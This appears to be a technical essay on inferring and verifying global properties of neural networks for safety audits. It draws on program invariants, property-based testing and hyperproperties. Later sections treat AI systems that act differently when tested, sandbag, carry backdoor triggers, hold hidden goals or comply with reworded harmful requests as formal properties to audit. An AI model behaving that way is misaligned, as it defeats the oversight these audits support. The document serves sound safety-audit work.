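# Inferring and checking global behavioural properties of neural networks for safety audits

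## Invariants and specifications in software, and what a trained network lacks

A neural network is a function with many numerical parameters, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a body of data. Safety auditors want to know about a network's global properties, which concern its behaviour over a whole set or distribution of inputs. For example, they may want to know whether the network contains a trigger, meaning an input pattern that switches it into behaviour it otherwise does not show, or whether being tested changes its behaviour. No single output can establish that a network has a global property, though a single bad output is sometimes enough to refute the claim.

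Programmers have long faced the same difficulty. A sorting routine has to work on every list, but nobody can test every list. Some of their methods extract candidate properties from a running program, and others search for an input that violates a written property. Both kinds were developed for ordinary code, which gives an engineer several advantages that a trained network does not.

### Conditions on a sorting function

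Take a short function that sorts a list by inserting each element in its place:

```
def sort(xs):
    ys = []
    for x in xs:
        i = 0
        while i < len(ys) and ys[i] <= x:
            i = i + 1
        ys.insert(i, x)
    return ys
```

A precondition is a condition that must hold when the function starts. Here, xs must be a finite list whose elements can be compared with one another, so a caller who mixes numbers with words is at fault. A postcondition is a condition that must hold when the function returns. Here, ys must be in ascending order and contain the same elements as xs, each the same number of times.

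An invariant is a condition that holds on every run. This function works because of the invariant that, at the start of each pass through the outer loop, ys is in order and contains exactly the elements of xs read so far. This is true at first because ys is empty, and each pass preserves it. When the loop ends, all the elements have been read, so the postcondition follows. Similarly, an invariant of a neural network is a condition that holds on every input within a stated domain.

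An engineer can infer properties from a program, producing conditions that nobody had written down, or check whether the program meets a condition that is already written. An inferred condition may be false, and a check is only as useful as the condition someone thought to write.

### How Daikon infers likely invariants

Daikon is the best-known tool for inferring invariants from program runs. In *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution*, Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues (2001) first tried it on textbook programs whose correct conditions had already been published. One of these programs sums the elements of an array B of length N and stores the total in a variable S.

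Daikon first instruments the program by inserting code at the function's entry and exit, and optionally at the head of each loop, to write the current value of every variable in scope to a file. The engineer then runs the program on a set of tests, in this case 100 random arrays of 7 to 13 elements with values between −100 and 100. Daikon adds derived variables to the recorded ones, such as the length of an array or the sum of its elements, which may not appear in the program text.

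Daikon then generates candidate invariants from a fixed library of templates: a variable is constant, lies in a range, or is never zero; one variable is smaller than another, or is a linear function of it; three variables are linearly related. It fills each template with every variable, pair or triple that fits, and checks the resulting candidates against the recorded values, one sample at a time. It permanently discards a candidate at the first sample that contradicts it. Most false candidates are eliminated early, so the amount of computation depends mainly on how many candidates survive.

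A last filter removes surviving candidates that could easily be coincidences. Suppose a variable takes values in a range of size r that includes zero, and zero never appeared in s samples. If the values were uniformly random, the probability of that would be (1 − 1/r)^s. With r = 10, this probability first falls below 1 per cent at 44 samples, so a 1 per cent limit keeps "x is never 0" out of the report until then. Ernst and colleagues used that limit for their demonstration but recommended a much smaller one for real work, because a tool that tests millions of candidates at 1 per cent will report thousands of coincidences. The probability helps decide whether a candidate is worth reporting, but they warned that it does not measure confidence that the candidate holds on all inputs.

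Daikon reports the remaining conditions as likely invariants, meaning that they held on all observed runs but have not been proved. For the array program, these included the real postcondition, S = sum(B). They also included N = size(B), on which the program's correctness depends and which the textbook had left out of its formal specification. Two others, "N is between 7 and 13" and "every element is at least −100", were facts about the test arrays rather than the program. Conditions specific to those arrays disappeared when the researchers used a different set of 100 arrays, drawn from exponential distributions.

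An inferred condition can be useful even when someone doubts it. Two programmers had to extend an uncommented 563-line C program, and Ernst and colleagues gave them Daikon's output for it. The programmers expected one index always to be strictly smaller than another, but Daikon reported only that it was smaller or equal. They looked up the runs in which the two were equal and found that the program wrote past the end of an array. Apparently no one had noticed this error, despite a suite of 5,542 tests.

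### Why most of the output is false

Denmat, Gotlieb and Ducassé (2005), in *Proving or Disproving Likely Invariants with Constraint Reasoning*, put inference and checking side by side on a toy function. It takes two integers, n and r, and returns r + 1 if n is positive and odd, and r otherwise. Daikon watched 25 tests that between them covered every branch, with a loop that ran anywhere from 0 to 454 times, and proposed three conditions:

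- if r is 0, the result is 0;
- if the result is 0, r was 0;
- the result is never smaller than r.

Denmat and colleagues then translated the function into a system of constraints, added the negation of each condition in turn, and ran a solver on the result. Any solution is a counterexample. If the solver shows that none exists, the condition is a true invariant, and if it runs too long, the condition remains undecided. The first two conditions were false (r = 0 with n = 1 gives 1, and r = −1 with n = 1 gives 0) and the third was true. The tests had covered every branch but happened to omit the combinations that would have exposed the false conditions.

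The proportions are similar on real code. Hellendoorn, Polozov and colleagues (2019), in *Are My Invariants Valid?*, ran Daikon over the complete test suites of seven large open-source projects, picked 35 methods at random, and had experienced developers judge all 499 pre- and postconditions that Daikon proposed for them. The developers rated 31.7 per cent valid, 42.6 per cent invalid, and 25.7 per cent irrelevant because they mentioned nothing the method used. Half of the preconditions were invalid, a higher share than for postconditions.

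In one of their cases, a method named Increment adds a number to a counter. The test suite calls Increment many times, but only once per counter, so the counter was at zero before every recorded call. Daikon therefore proposed a false precondition, that the counter is zero, and a false postcondition, that the counter afterwards equals the number just added. Recorded runs cover only the states the tests reached, so the runs alone don't distinguish a condition that holds for the program from one that holds only in the tests. More tests would remove this particular error, but Hellendoorn and colleagues point out that their seven projects were already well tested, and argue that the state of a large program is too complex for executions alone to capture.

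*Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection* (Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg, 2026) replaces the templates with a language model that generates candidate conditions from the source code, then uses test runs to eliminate false ones. In samples of 50 conditions from each tool, reviewers judged 18 per cent of the new tool's conditions false, compared with 76 per cent of Daikon's. The new tool's conditions exposed 9 of 25 real bugs, while Daikon's exposed 4.

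### Mining a protocol from traces

Daikon's conditions each hold at one point in a program, but many rules of software concern the order of operations, such as opening a file before reading it and closing it afterwards. *Mining Specifications* (Ammons, Bodík and Larus, 2002) introduced the term "specification mining" for learning such rules from runs. The term has since widened to cover any way of extracting a description of a system's behaviour from its runs, code or internals.

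Ammons and colleagues use a network server as their running example. The server should create a socket (an endpoint for connections), bind it to an address, listen, accept connections one after another, read and write on each, and close everything at the end. The researchers recorded the calls that working programs made, with their arguments and return values. They cut each recording into short scenarios, each about a few related objects, and replaced particular socket numbers with standard names so that equivalent scenarios looked alike. A learning algorithm then fitted a finite-state automaton (a diagram of states and permitted steps) to the scenarios, weighting each step by how often it occurred. Finally, the researchers deleted the rarely used steps.

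That deletion rests on their stated assumption that common behaviour is usually correct. This lets the miner recover the right protocol from programs that contain bugs. Their example server has a bug, a return statement that leaves the socket open, and a verification tool given the mined rule could find it. The assumption suits a safety audit poorly, because a trigger is rare behaviour by design and a method that discards rare steps as noise would discard the evidence of it.

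Mining also has a theoretical limit. Ammons and colleagues tried several exact statements of their problem and found that the general ones have no solution. Part of the reason, which goes back to a theorem by E. Mark Gold, is that any finite collection of examples from an infinite set of correct behaviours could also have come from a finite set, and the examples alone give no reason to prefer one over the other. Ammons and colleagues settled for a learner that has no guarantee but produced compact automata in practice.

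### QuickCheck and the oracle problem

*QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000), a tool for the programming language Haskell, instead requires the programmer to state what should hold, then searches for cases where it does not. This approach is now known as property-based testing.

The programmer writes a property as a small function that returns true or false. For example, reversing two joined lists should give the reversed second list followed by the reversed first. QuickCheck tests this property on 100 random pairs of lists. If the programmer writes the property with the reversed lists in the wrong order, QuickCheck reports a counterexample after one test, the pair [2] and [−2, 1].

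The random inputs come from a generator, and a poor generator can make a passed test nearly worthless. To test a function that inserts an element into an ordered list, Claessen and Hughes generated random lists and kept the ordered ones. All 100 tests passed, but short lists are far more likely to be ordered by chance, and in one such run only 19 of the 100 lists had more than one element. In a larger case study, over 95 per cent of the relevant tests were trivial, and they wrote of a "false sense of security". A purpose-built generator reduced the trivial share to 20–25 per cent.

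When a test fails, the failing input may be too large to understand. Shrinking addresses this by trying smaller variants of the input and keeping any that still fail. Andy Gill, an early QuickCheck user, added shrinking to the tool. *SmartCheck* (Pike, 2014) measured the effect of shrinking on a small program that takes five lists of 16-bit integers and fails when a sum overflows. Without shrinking, the average counterexample contained 83 numbers. Pike's shrinking tool reduced the average to 6, though two are enough to cause the failure. Finding the smallest failing input is usually impractical because it requires showing that every smaller input passes, so tools stop at one that is small enough to read.

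Testing also needs an oracle, which decides whether an output is acceptable, and the difficulty of obtaining one is called the oracle problem. Claessen and Hughes mention the usual ways around it, such as comparing the output with that of an older or slower version of the program, or checking the answer directly when that is easier than computing it. Sorting can be checked directly, but the oracle must test both parts of the postcondition, that the output is in order and that it has the same elements as the input. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* that an oracle that checks only the order will pass a function that throws elements away.

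### What changes with a trained network

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, describe the common view of neural networks as programs that emerge from data, without direct human guidance on how to perform the computation. The software methods rely largely on that guidance.

Source code contains clues to what its programmer intended. In one method that Hellendoorn and colleagues examined, Daikon had proposed that a certain stream is never null, the value that stands for "no object". The method's first line tests whether the stream is null, so a reader can tell that the programmer expected this case and reject the proposed condition. To measure how much such clues help, the researchers trained a model to rank valid conditions above invalid ones. Given the method's code, the model ordered a valid and an invalid condition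 correctly about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for a version that saw only the conditions and 50 per cent for guessing. The template-free detector also uses such clues, as do two tools studied by Naziri and colleagues, in which language models write property-based tests. For 78 per cent of the better tool's tests, the property came from the program's documentation. A network's weights contain no null checks or comments. Its developer may publish a description of how it ought to behave, but nobody can identify the weights that implement any given sentence of that description.

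The variables in a network also have no names. Their values are easier to record than a program's, because an auditor with access to the weights can save the output of every unit on every input. But the templates are harder to use. The two programmers could use "smaller or equal" because they had an idea of what each index was for. "Unit 212 never exceeds unit 3,017" may be just as true, but an auditor learns nothing from it. A layer of 4,096 units also has about 8.4 million pairs and 11 billion triples, so the report would consist mostly of the coincidences that Ernst and colleagues worried about.

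Verification tools for neural networks mostly handle specifications of the form "for every x, if P(x) then Q(f(x))", where P is a precondition on the input and Q is a postcondition on the output. People can write these when the inputs are physical quantities. Cordeiro and colleagues cite ACAS Xu, a network that gives collision-avoidance advice to aircraft from five measurements such as distances, angles and speeds. Its engineers wrote nine properties, one of which says that if an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the network does not advise "clear of conflict". For a network that classifies photographs, even P is hard to write. It should describe the inputs the network will receive in use, but in most cases that set has no precise mathematical definition. The usual substitute is a small region around each training example.

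Language models differ even more from ordinary software. Their input text has no natural limit on length, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are some 10^94 possible prompts of just 20 tokens. Their outputs are usually random, because the model draws each token from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce both acceptable and unacceptable answers. One bad answer still refutes the claim that a model never behaves a certain way, but a good answer doesn't show that even the same prompt will always be safe, so the claim often has to be about a probability instead. Randomness also makes shrinking less reliable. If a shortened prompt doesn't reproduce the bad answer, the removed words may have mattered, or the model may have drawn an acceptable answer by chance. Few properties of text also have an oracle as clear as "the list is in order".

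### An example network

A network small enough to work out by hand makes these terms concrete. It has two inputs and two hidden units:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2)

ReLU returns the larger of zero and its argument, and a unit is "on" when that argument is positive. Let both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Then x1 + x2 is never negative, so the first unit returns it unchanged. The second unit is on only when x1 is greater than x2. In that case the output is (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2), which is 2·x1; otherwise it is x1 + x2. In both cases the output is the larger of x1 + x2 and 2·x1.

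Three invariants follow:

- The output is at most 2, because neither x1 + x2 nor 2·x1 can exceed 2.
- The output never falls when an input rises. This is less obvious from the formula, in which x2 appears once with a minus sign. But while the second unit is on, what x2 takes away there it adds in the first unit, and the output stays level.
- The output equals x1 + x2 whenever the second unit is off.

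The first and third are claims about each input separately. The second compares two runs, so it is a hyperproperty, a property of a set of runs. No template restricted to one run at a time can express it. Cordeiro and colleagues note that VNN-LIB, the standard format for specifying properties for network verifiers, could not express properties that mention hidden units, and could express hyperproperties only with special tooling. Of the three, only the bound therefore fits the format directly. The third fits once someone has worked out that "the second unit is off" means x1 ≤ x2. This is easy here, but finding such a condition in a large network is a research problem.

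Now suppose that an auditor cannot see the formula and has only four runs:

| x1 | x2 | Second unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | off | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | off | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | off | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | on | 1.8 |

A range template fitted to these runs gives "the output is between 0.8 and 1.8". Both bounds are wrong, since the input (0, 0) gives 0 and (1, 0) gives 2. Like "N is between 7 and 13", the range describes only the runs it was fitted to.

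The true invariants depend just as much on the stated domain. At x1 = 1 and x2 = −3, the output is 4, which breaks the bound, and raising x2 to −2 lowers the output to 3. At x1 = −2 and x2 = −1, the second unit is off, but the output is 0 and x1 + x2 is −3.

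## Which safety properties are claims about a whole model

The small network's invariants were true on one domain and false on a larger one, so a claim about a model means little without a stated domain. The claim's logical form matters just as much, because it determines what evidence could refute the claim. For example, one set of working instructions from the model would refute "the model never explains how to make a nerve agent" and prove "the model can explain how to make a nerve agent", even though both claims concern the same prompts and answers.

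A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts the claims in safety cases by the kind of assurance they offer. One absolute claim is that a system is "acceptably safe for document summarisation within approved enterprise environments", and one marginal claim is that a system is at least as safe as its predecessor. These categories help an engineer organise an argument, but an auditor cannot test "acceptably safe" until someone breaks it down into narrower claims. Many of those narrower claims take one of the five forms in the table, where f(x) is the model's output on input x and "for all" covers the stated domain.

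| Form | Formula | Safety example | Evidence that refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | for all x: f(x) is acceptable | The model never gives synthesis instructions | One input with a bad output |
| Every pair of inputs | for all related x, x′: f(x) and f(x′) fit together | A risk score never falls when a risk factor rises | One pair whose outputs do not fit |
| A trigger for all inputs | there is a t such that for all x: f(x with t added) is the attacker's target | The model has a backdoor | For every possible t, an input on which it fails |
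| Frequency | P(f(x) is bad) ≤ p, for x drawn from a distribution D | At most one conversation in 100,000 contains a harmful answer | A random sample with too many bad outputs, at a stated confidence |
| Some input | there is an x: f(x) succeeds | The model can break into a secured server | Failure on every input |

A developer usually wants to deny that a model has a trigger or a dangerous capability. Negating a claim swaps "there is" and "for all", so "the model lacks this capability" means that the model fails on every input.

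### One counterexample and many passes

A single bad output refutes a claim about every input. No finite number of good outputs proves it, unless they cover the whole domain.

Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, used this asymmetry to test system cards, the documents in which developers describe how a model behaves and how they evaluated it. They took 97 harmful requests from a public benchmark, more than 95 per cent of which Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both refused, and generated 1,836 variants by systematically changing the wording. They then looked for cases where a model refused the original but complied with the variant. Automated classifiers flagged 312 such cases, but human reviewers confirmed only 19. In the others, the variant had lost its harmful intent or the model had not really complied. The 19 cases contradicted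 6 of the 9 documented claims that the benchmark covered and a refusal could test. For the remaining three, Moshood and colleagues report only that they observed no counterexample, which they do not treat as verification.

One counterexample is therefore enough to refute a universal claim, but an auditor still needs a reliable way to check that the counterexample is real. An auditor who trusted the classifiers would have reported 293 false counterexamples.

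A claim about a whole model also needs an agreed domain. The card for Claude Opus 4.8 discusses the model's results on a social bias benchmark and says that its tendency to abstain "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs". The model refused a request for slurs against one ethnic group but answered a reworded request about another group in all five runs. Moshood and colleagues count this as a counterexample, but someone who reads the remark as covering only the benchmark could reply that the request lies outside its domain.

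### Trace properties and hyperproperties

An auditor can check a claim about every input one run at a time, but many safety claims cannot be checked this way. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the standard definition of this distinction. It represents a run by its trace, the sequence of states the system passes through, and a system by the set of all its traces. A trace property is a set of permitted traces, and a system satisfies it if all the system's traces are in that set. For example, "The system may not write to the network after reading from a file" is a trace property, because an auditor can tell from a single trace whether a write follows a read.

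A hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems, where each system is a set of traces. Whether one trace is acceptable can therefore depend on which other traces the system has. Clarkson and Schneider illustrate this with response times. "In each run, the mean response time is below one second" is a trace property. "The mean response time over all runs is below one second" is a hyperproperty, since a slow run is acceptable if enough of the others are fast.

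In a network where information flows only from input to output, the trace is the list of values that the layers take in turn. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) points out that if the network is deterministic, the input alone determines this trace. A hyperproperty of such a network is therefore a condition on several inputs and their outputs.

Doubling one weight in the example network shows how outputs can look acceptable singly and still violate such a condition:

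g(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + 2·ReLU(x1 − x2)

Suppose a hospital uses g as a risk score from 0 to 3, and both inputs are risk factors between 0 and 1. A patient with factors (0.9, 0.1) gets a score of 2.6, and a patient with factors (0.9, 0.5) gets 2.2. Both scores are in range and plausible for someone whose first factor is so high. But the second patient has the lower score despite having the same first factor and a worse second one. A doctor who saw only one of the two patients could not notice the fault.

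Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty k-safety if k finite traces are enough to expose any violation. The hospital's requirement is a 2-safety property, because two patients are enough to expose a violation. Clarkson and Schneider also prove that any k-safety property of a system is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of k copies of the system running side by side. For the hospital, the combined network takes two patients, applies g to each, and outputs the second score minus the first. The requirement is then that, on every single run of this larger network, the output must not be negative if the second patient's factors are at least as high as the first's.

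Some violations take more than two runs to expose. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that splits a secret into k shares. Any single run may reveal one share, but the system must never reveal all k across its runs. AI agents can fail in a similar way. In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues warn that a judge who reads one trace at a time will miss failures visible only across traces. This problem arises with misuse campaigns and covert sabotage.

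### Four properties of pairs

The hospital requires monotonicity. For all x and x′ in the domain, if x′ differs from x only in having a larger value of a chosen input, then f(x) ≤ f(x′). Wurm (2026) notes in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that regulation imposes such constraints in credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of clinical decision support.

Counterfactual fairness compares each person with an altered version of the same person. In Wurm's formulation, a map ι changes a protected attribute, such as sex, and leaves everything else the same. The model f must then make the same decision for x and ι(x), for every x. A single applicant whose loan decision changes with the recorded sex shows that the model violates this property. Wurm's formulation is simpler than the original definition, which uses a causal model to also change any features the attribute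 influences.

Noninterference comes from computer security. Finkbeiner's *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2023) traces it to Goguen and Meseguer (1982), who required that a user with high clearance have no effect on what a user with low clearance observes. Wurm applies it to a network f by dividing each input into a public part and a secret part, and requiring that f(x) = f(x′) whenever x and x′ have the same public part.

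In the original example network, let x1 be public and x2 secret. Wherever x1 is at least as large as x2, the output is 2·x1, so x2 has no effect and noninterference holds. It does not hold over the whole square, because with x1 fixed at 0.2, changing x2 from 0.1 to 0.6 changes the output from 0.4 to 0.8.

Global robustness requires that similar inputs receive similar outputs everywhere in the domain. The obvious formula, that any two inputs within a distance δ of each other must fall in the same class, is too strict, as Boetius and Leue (2023) observe in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*. Any input can be reached from any other in steps shorter than δ, so if no step may change the class, the network has to put every input in the same class.

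Boetius and Leue give two workable versions of global robustness. The first limits how far the scores can move. For all x and x′, if no coordinate differs by more than δ, then no output differs by more than ε. The example network satisfies this with ε = 2δ, since neither x1 + x2 nor 2·x1 can change by more than 2δ. The second gives a classifier an extra class meaning "not robust here", which it can assign to inputs near a decision boundary. Some researchers instead require robustness only where the network is confident.

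### Robustness near the test points

Most work on verifying networks has dealt with local robustness, which Cordeiro and colleagues write as follows. For a fixed input x̂ and all x, if x is within ε of x̂, then f(x) is within δ of f(x̂). (Here ε limits the change in the input and δ the change in the output.)

The formula for local robustness resembles the global one, but x̂ is now a fixed input, such as one test photograph, whose output the auditor already knows. One further run can refute local robustness at x̂, so it is an ordinary property rather than a hyperproperty. In global robustness neither input is fixed, and Boetius and Leue stress that only the pair forms a counterexample.

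A guarantee around x̂ also does not cover inputs far from it. If an auditor proves local robustness within 0.05, in both coordinates, of each of the four runs of the example network listed earlier, the four squares cover 4 per cent of the domain. For a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, a region of the same radius covers only 10^−784 of the input space. Proofs around 60,000 such images would together cover less than 10^−779 of it.

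Nearly all of the uncovered space is visual noise that no camera would produce, and Cordeiro and colleagues see no reason to require any particular behaviour there. But most realistic new images also fall outside the regions, because a new handwritten digit will almost always differ from every stored one by more than 0.05 in at least one pixel. Boetius and Leue think it highly likely that a network in use will receive inputs unlike any known ones.

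### The same behaviour with and without a test

"The model behaves the same whether or not it is being tested" is a noninterference claim. Divide each prompt into a task t and a cue c, where the cue is whatever indicates that this is, or is not, a test. The task is the public part and the cue is the secret part:

for all t, c, c′: f(t, c) = f(t, c′)

Comparing a model's answers to the same chemistry question can reveal that it answers wrongly in a test but correctly when nothing suggests a test. The wrong answer alone would look like a mistake. Because the evidence comes from a pair of runs, *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) classes both test-dependent behaviour and sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance, as 2-safety properties.

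The formula assumes that an auditor can separate the cue from the task, which may be difficult. If a made-up company's files contain one conveniently incriminating e-mail, that e-mail is part of the task and also a hint that the company is fictional. Stating the property therefore requires deciding which features count as cues.

Wurm argues that exact noninterference is the wrong specification for a trained model. If the secret part correlates with anything at all in the training data, the network will fail the condition, typically by a margin too small to matter. What practitioners want is that the output should not depend appreciably on the secret. For matched pairs, with d measuring the distance between outputs, the approximate version is:

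for all t, c, c′: d(f(t, c), f(t, c′)) ≤ ε

Wurm's own approximate version compares two populations of inputs without matching up the pairs. It requires every output from one population to lie within δ of some output from the other, and vice versa. This suits a privacy audit, which checks whether an observer could tell the two populations apart, but it is too weak to detect test-dependence. For example, a model could refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones during tests, and do the reverse at all other times. The set of outputs would be "refuse" and "answer" in both situations, so the distance between the sets would be zero even though the model's behaviour changes on every task.

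Language models usually sample their answers, so f(t, c) is a probability distribution over answers. Requiring only that the same answers be possible under both cues would be too weak. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, chosen at random. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, but if the three choices are equally likely, the output equals the secret two times in three. A version that always outputs the secret bit reveals it completely, even though the original could produce every run of this version. Removing runs can therefore break a hyperproperty, though it can never break a trace property. So if an auditor shows that a language model can give the same answers under both cues, the result may not hold when the model samples only its most likely answers.

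The probabilistic form requires the distributions to be equal or, in the approximate version, close. Closeness can be measured by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of answers. Because the wording of answers varies so much, an auditor may prefer to compare one feature, such as whether the model refuses. A model that refuses a certain request 97 per cent of the time with a test cue and 94 per cent without one fails exact equality but meets a tolerance of five percentage points on refusals.

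Agents raise a further problem because they may encounter the cue partway through a task. *Disintegration Temporal Logic for Probabilistic Hyperproperties* (2026) contrasts two definitions of probabilistic noninterference. The weaker one requires the same distribution of visible behaviour from any two starting states that look alike to the observer. The stronger one requires visible behaviour to be independent of the hidden history at every step. Suppose an agent begins an ordinary programming task and opens a folder of grading scripts on its tenth step. The weaker definition covers only what was hidden at the start, so the agent could change its behaviour after opening the folder and still satisfy it.

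If a deterministic model gives different answers to the same task under two cues, those answers refute the claim that it behaves the same under both. They don't refute that claim for a model that samples, because it might have given either answer under either cue. Xu shows that when the same answers are possible under both cues, no finite set of runs can establish a difference with certainty.

### Triggers, frequencies and capabilities

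The definition of a backdoor combines "there is" with "for all". In Wurm's formula, a trigger τ is a set of values written over a fixed part of the input, and a network has a backdoor if there is a τ such that, for all inputs x, the network assigns x with τ written over it to the attacker's target class. The example network has a similar property, since setting x1 to 0.5 forces the output to at least 1, whatever x2 is. Setting x1 to 0.4 does not, because the output is only 0.8 when x2 is 0.

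No single run can prove or disprove such a claim. To prove that a backdoor exists, an auditor has to find a trigger and show that it works on every input, while proving that there is none requires finding, for every possible trigger, an input on which it fails. This alternation between "there is" and "for all" makes the problem harder than certifying robustness, and it also limits what anyone can learn by observing runs. In *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces*, Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa (2025) give the example of a rule that every run must look, to the public, like some run that starts from a public state. A monitor can never report a violation, because the matching run may still come, or report that the rule holds, because the next run may have no match. In general, a monitor cannot reach a verdict from observations alone when "for all" and "there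 is" alternate over a system's runs. Auditors have an advantage over monitors because they can choose the inputs and sometimes inspect the weights.

Auditors may not need to establish a claim about the whole model. If adding an odd phrase to one prompt makes a model write malicious code, that output refutes "the model never writes malicious code", even if nobody knows how many other prompts the phrase would affect.

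Some safety claims limit how often a harm occurs instead of saying that it never does. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) contrasts the claim that a system "does not pose any cyber-risk" with the claim that the probability of cyber misuse above a stated level of harm is no more than some percentage. The weaker claim may be more useful because the argument for it can deserve more confidence. One bad output does not refute it, and even a run of bad outputs refutes it only statistically, as with the mean response time, where enough fast runs could still follow the slow ones. The claim also depends on the distribution D. A bound of one harmful answer in a million ordinary conversations gives no assurance against an attacker who searches for the exception.

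For a dangerous capability, the asymmetry is reversed. One success proves that the capability exists, but no number of failures proves that it doesn't, because a better prompt might have worked. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) shows how hard it is to support a claim that a model lacks such a capability. Google DeepMind had argued that a model without enough stealth and situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, but this claim covered inputs that the evidence did not. The reviewers objected that the reasoning applied only to harm through scheming in a particular internal deployment, while the headline claim had no such limit. They also pointed out that a model without situational awareness might receive the relevant information in its context window (the text it is given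 to work on).

System cards also contain existence claims. One such claim, examined by Moshood and colleagues, is that models will "occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts", even without elaborate attacks. If a model refuses a request and then complies with a variant, that is evidence for this claim but against a claim that the model refuses such requests.

### Claims about hidden goals

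It is not obvious that "The model has no hidden goal" belongs in the table. On one view it does, because having a goal means being disposed to act in ways that promote it. The claim is then universal, since it means that the model would not act for an undisclosed end in any possible situation. A goal that affected no output on any input would harm nobody. One action rarely refutes the claim, because it could be a mistake. Evidence against it would more likely be a set of runs in which the model takes different actions that all serve the same end.

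On the other view, a goal is part of the mechanism that produces the outputs, and two models can behave identically while having different mechanisms. The example network can illustrate this. The network

h(x1, x2) = ReLU(2·x1) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

gives exactly the same output as f for all inputs between 0 and 1. But "the second hidden unit is off whenever x2 is greater than x1" is true of f and false of h. No test within the domain can tell an auditor which of the two networks is running.

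The functions f and h behave differently outside the domain because their mechanisms differ. At x1 = 1 and x2 = −3, f gives 4 and h gives 2. A defender of the dispositional view can answer that the claim should have covered the larger domain from the start. That is correct in principle, but the domain would then have to include every situation the model might encounter, and nobody can list those for a language model. Knowing the mechanism is valuable because it may help auditors predict behaviour in situations that nobody thought to test. It does not replace the behavioural claim, since an auditor who finds a goal-like mechanism still has to work out when it would affect what the model does.

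*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes a related distinction between behavioural safety, the refusal of particular wordings of a request, and structural safety, a robust underlying tendency to avoid harm. It treats test results as evidence of structural safety only to the extent that they hold up across rewordings and new kinds of attack. However, Moshood and colleagues judged that prompts could test only 29 of the 56 safety claims they found in the two system cards. Most of the others concerned internal or otherwise unobservable behaviour, or evaluations that an outsider with access only to the deployed model cannot repeat.

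## Mining conditions from neuron activations

The recorded values of a network's hidden units mean little to a human reader. But in a ReLU network, just knowing which units were on or off is informative, because each unit works like an if-statement in a program. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the whole network computes a single linear formula.

*Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse et al., 2019) uses these summaries to do for networks roughly what Daikon does for programs. The auditor chooses an output property P in advance, and the method infers rules of the form "if these units are on and those units are off, the output has property P".

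### From recorded runs to a proved rule

Suppose P is "the network classifies the image as a 7". The auditor runs the network on many images and records which units in a chosen layer were on for each image and whether P held. A learning algorithm then fits a decision tree to these records. The tree is made up of tests such as "is unit 12 on?", and the algorithm chooses each test to separate the images where P held from those where it didn't.

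Each path through the tree is a list of units and their required states. If every recorded input that follows a path has the property, the path is pure and becomes a candidate precondition. A path's support is the number of recorded inputs that follow it.

At this stage the rule is only a likely invariant. Gopinath and colleagues pass candidate rules to Reluplex, a solver that searches for an input that fits the pattern but lacks the property. If no such input exists, the rule is proved. If the solver finds one, they tighten the pattern by also fixing every unit in the layer that had the same state on all the supporting inputs. If the solver still finds a counterexample, they fix the entire layer to its states on one supporting input, and they discard the pattern if that also fails.

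Four runs, listed earlier, are enough to mine a rule from the example network, f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2). Let P be "the output equals x1 + x2". The three runs with the second unit off satisfy P. The run with it on does not, because its output is 1.8 and its inputs add up to 1.0. A decision tree that tests only whether the second unit is on separates the two groups, and its pure path for P gives the rule "if the second unit is off, the output is x1 + x2".

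This is one of the network's known invariants for inputs between 0 and 1, so a solver can prove it there. If the domain included all real numbers, the solver could return the counterexample (−2, −1), where both units are off. The first unit was on in all three supporting runs, so tightening adds the condition that the first unit is on, and the new rule holds for every pair of real numbers.

Tightening doesn't always work, for example when P is instead "the output is at most 1.1". The same three runs have this property, so the tree proposes "if the second unit is off, the output is at most 1.1". But the input (1, 1) puts both units in the same states as in those runs and gives 2. No on-off pattern can exclude this counterexample, because the pattern determines which linear formula applies but not how large the result is.

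### Input properties and layer properties

A condition on hidden units is easier to understand when translated into a condition on the inputs. In the example, "the second unit is off" means x1 ≤ x2, which holds on a triangle covering half of the domain. Gopinath and colleagues prove that if the pattern also fixes every earlier unit that feeds into the ones it mentions, the translation always gives a convex region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points). They call a rule with such a pattern an input property.

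A layer property fixes units in one layer and leaves the earlier layers unconstrained. It can therefore cover many convex regions, including inputs that look quite different but that the network treats alike by that layer. The example network has only one hidden layer, so its rule is both an input property and a layer property.

In larger networks, input properties tend to hold on very few inputs. Gopinath and colleagues mined 22 input properties and 8 layer properties from a network with ten layers of ten units, using the MNIST handwritten digits. Half of the input properties held on 19 or fewer of the 60,000 training images, while every layer property held on at least 3,075. They found the input properties by a slower method than the decision tree. This method starts from one image, fixes every unit to its state on that image, then frees as many units as it can while the solver can still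 prove the rule.

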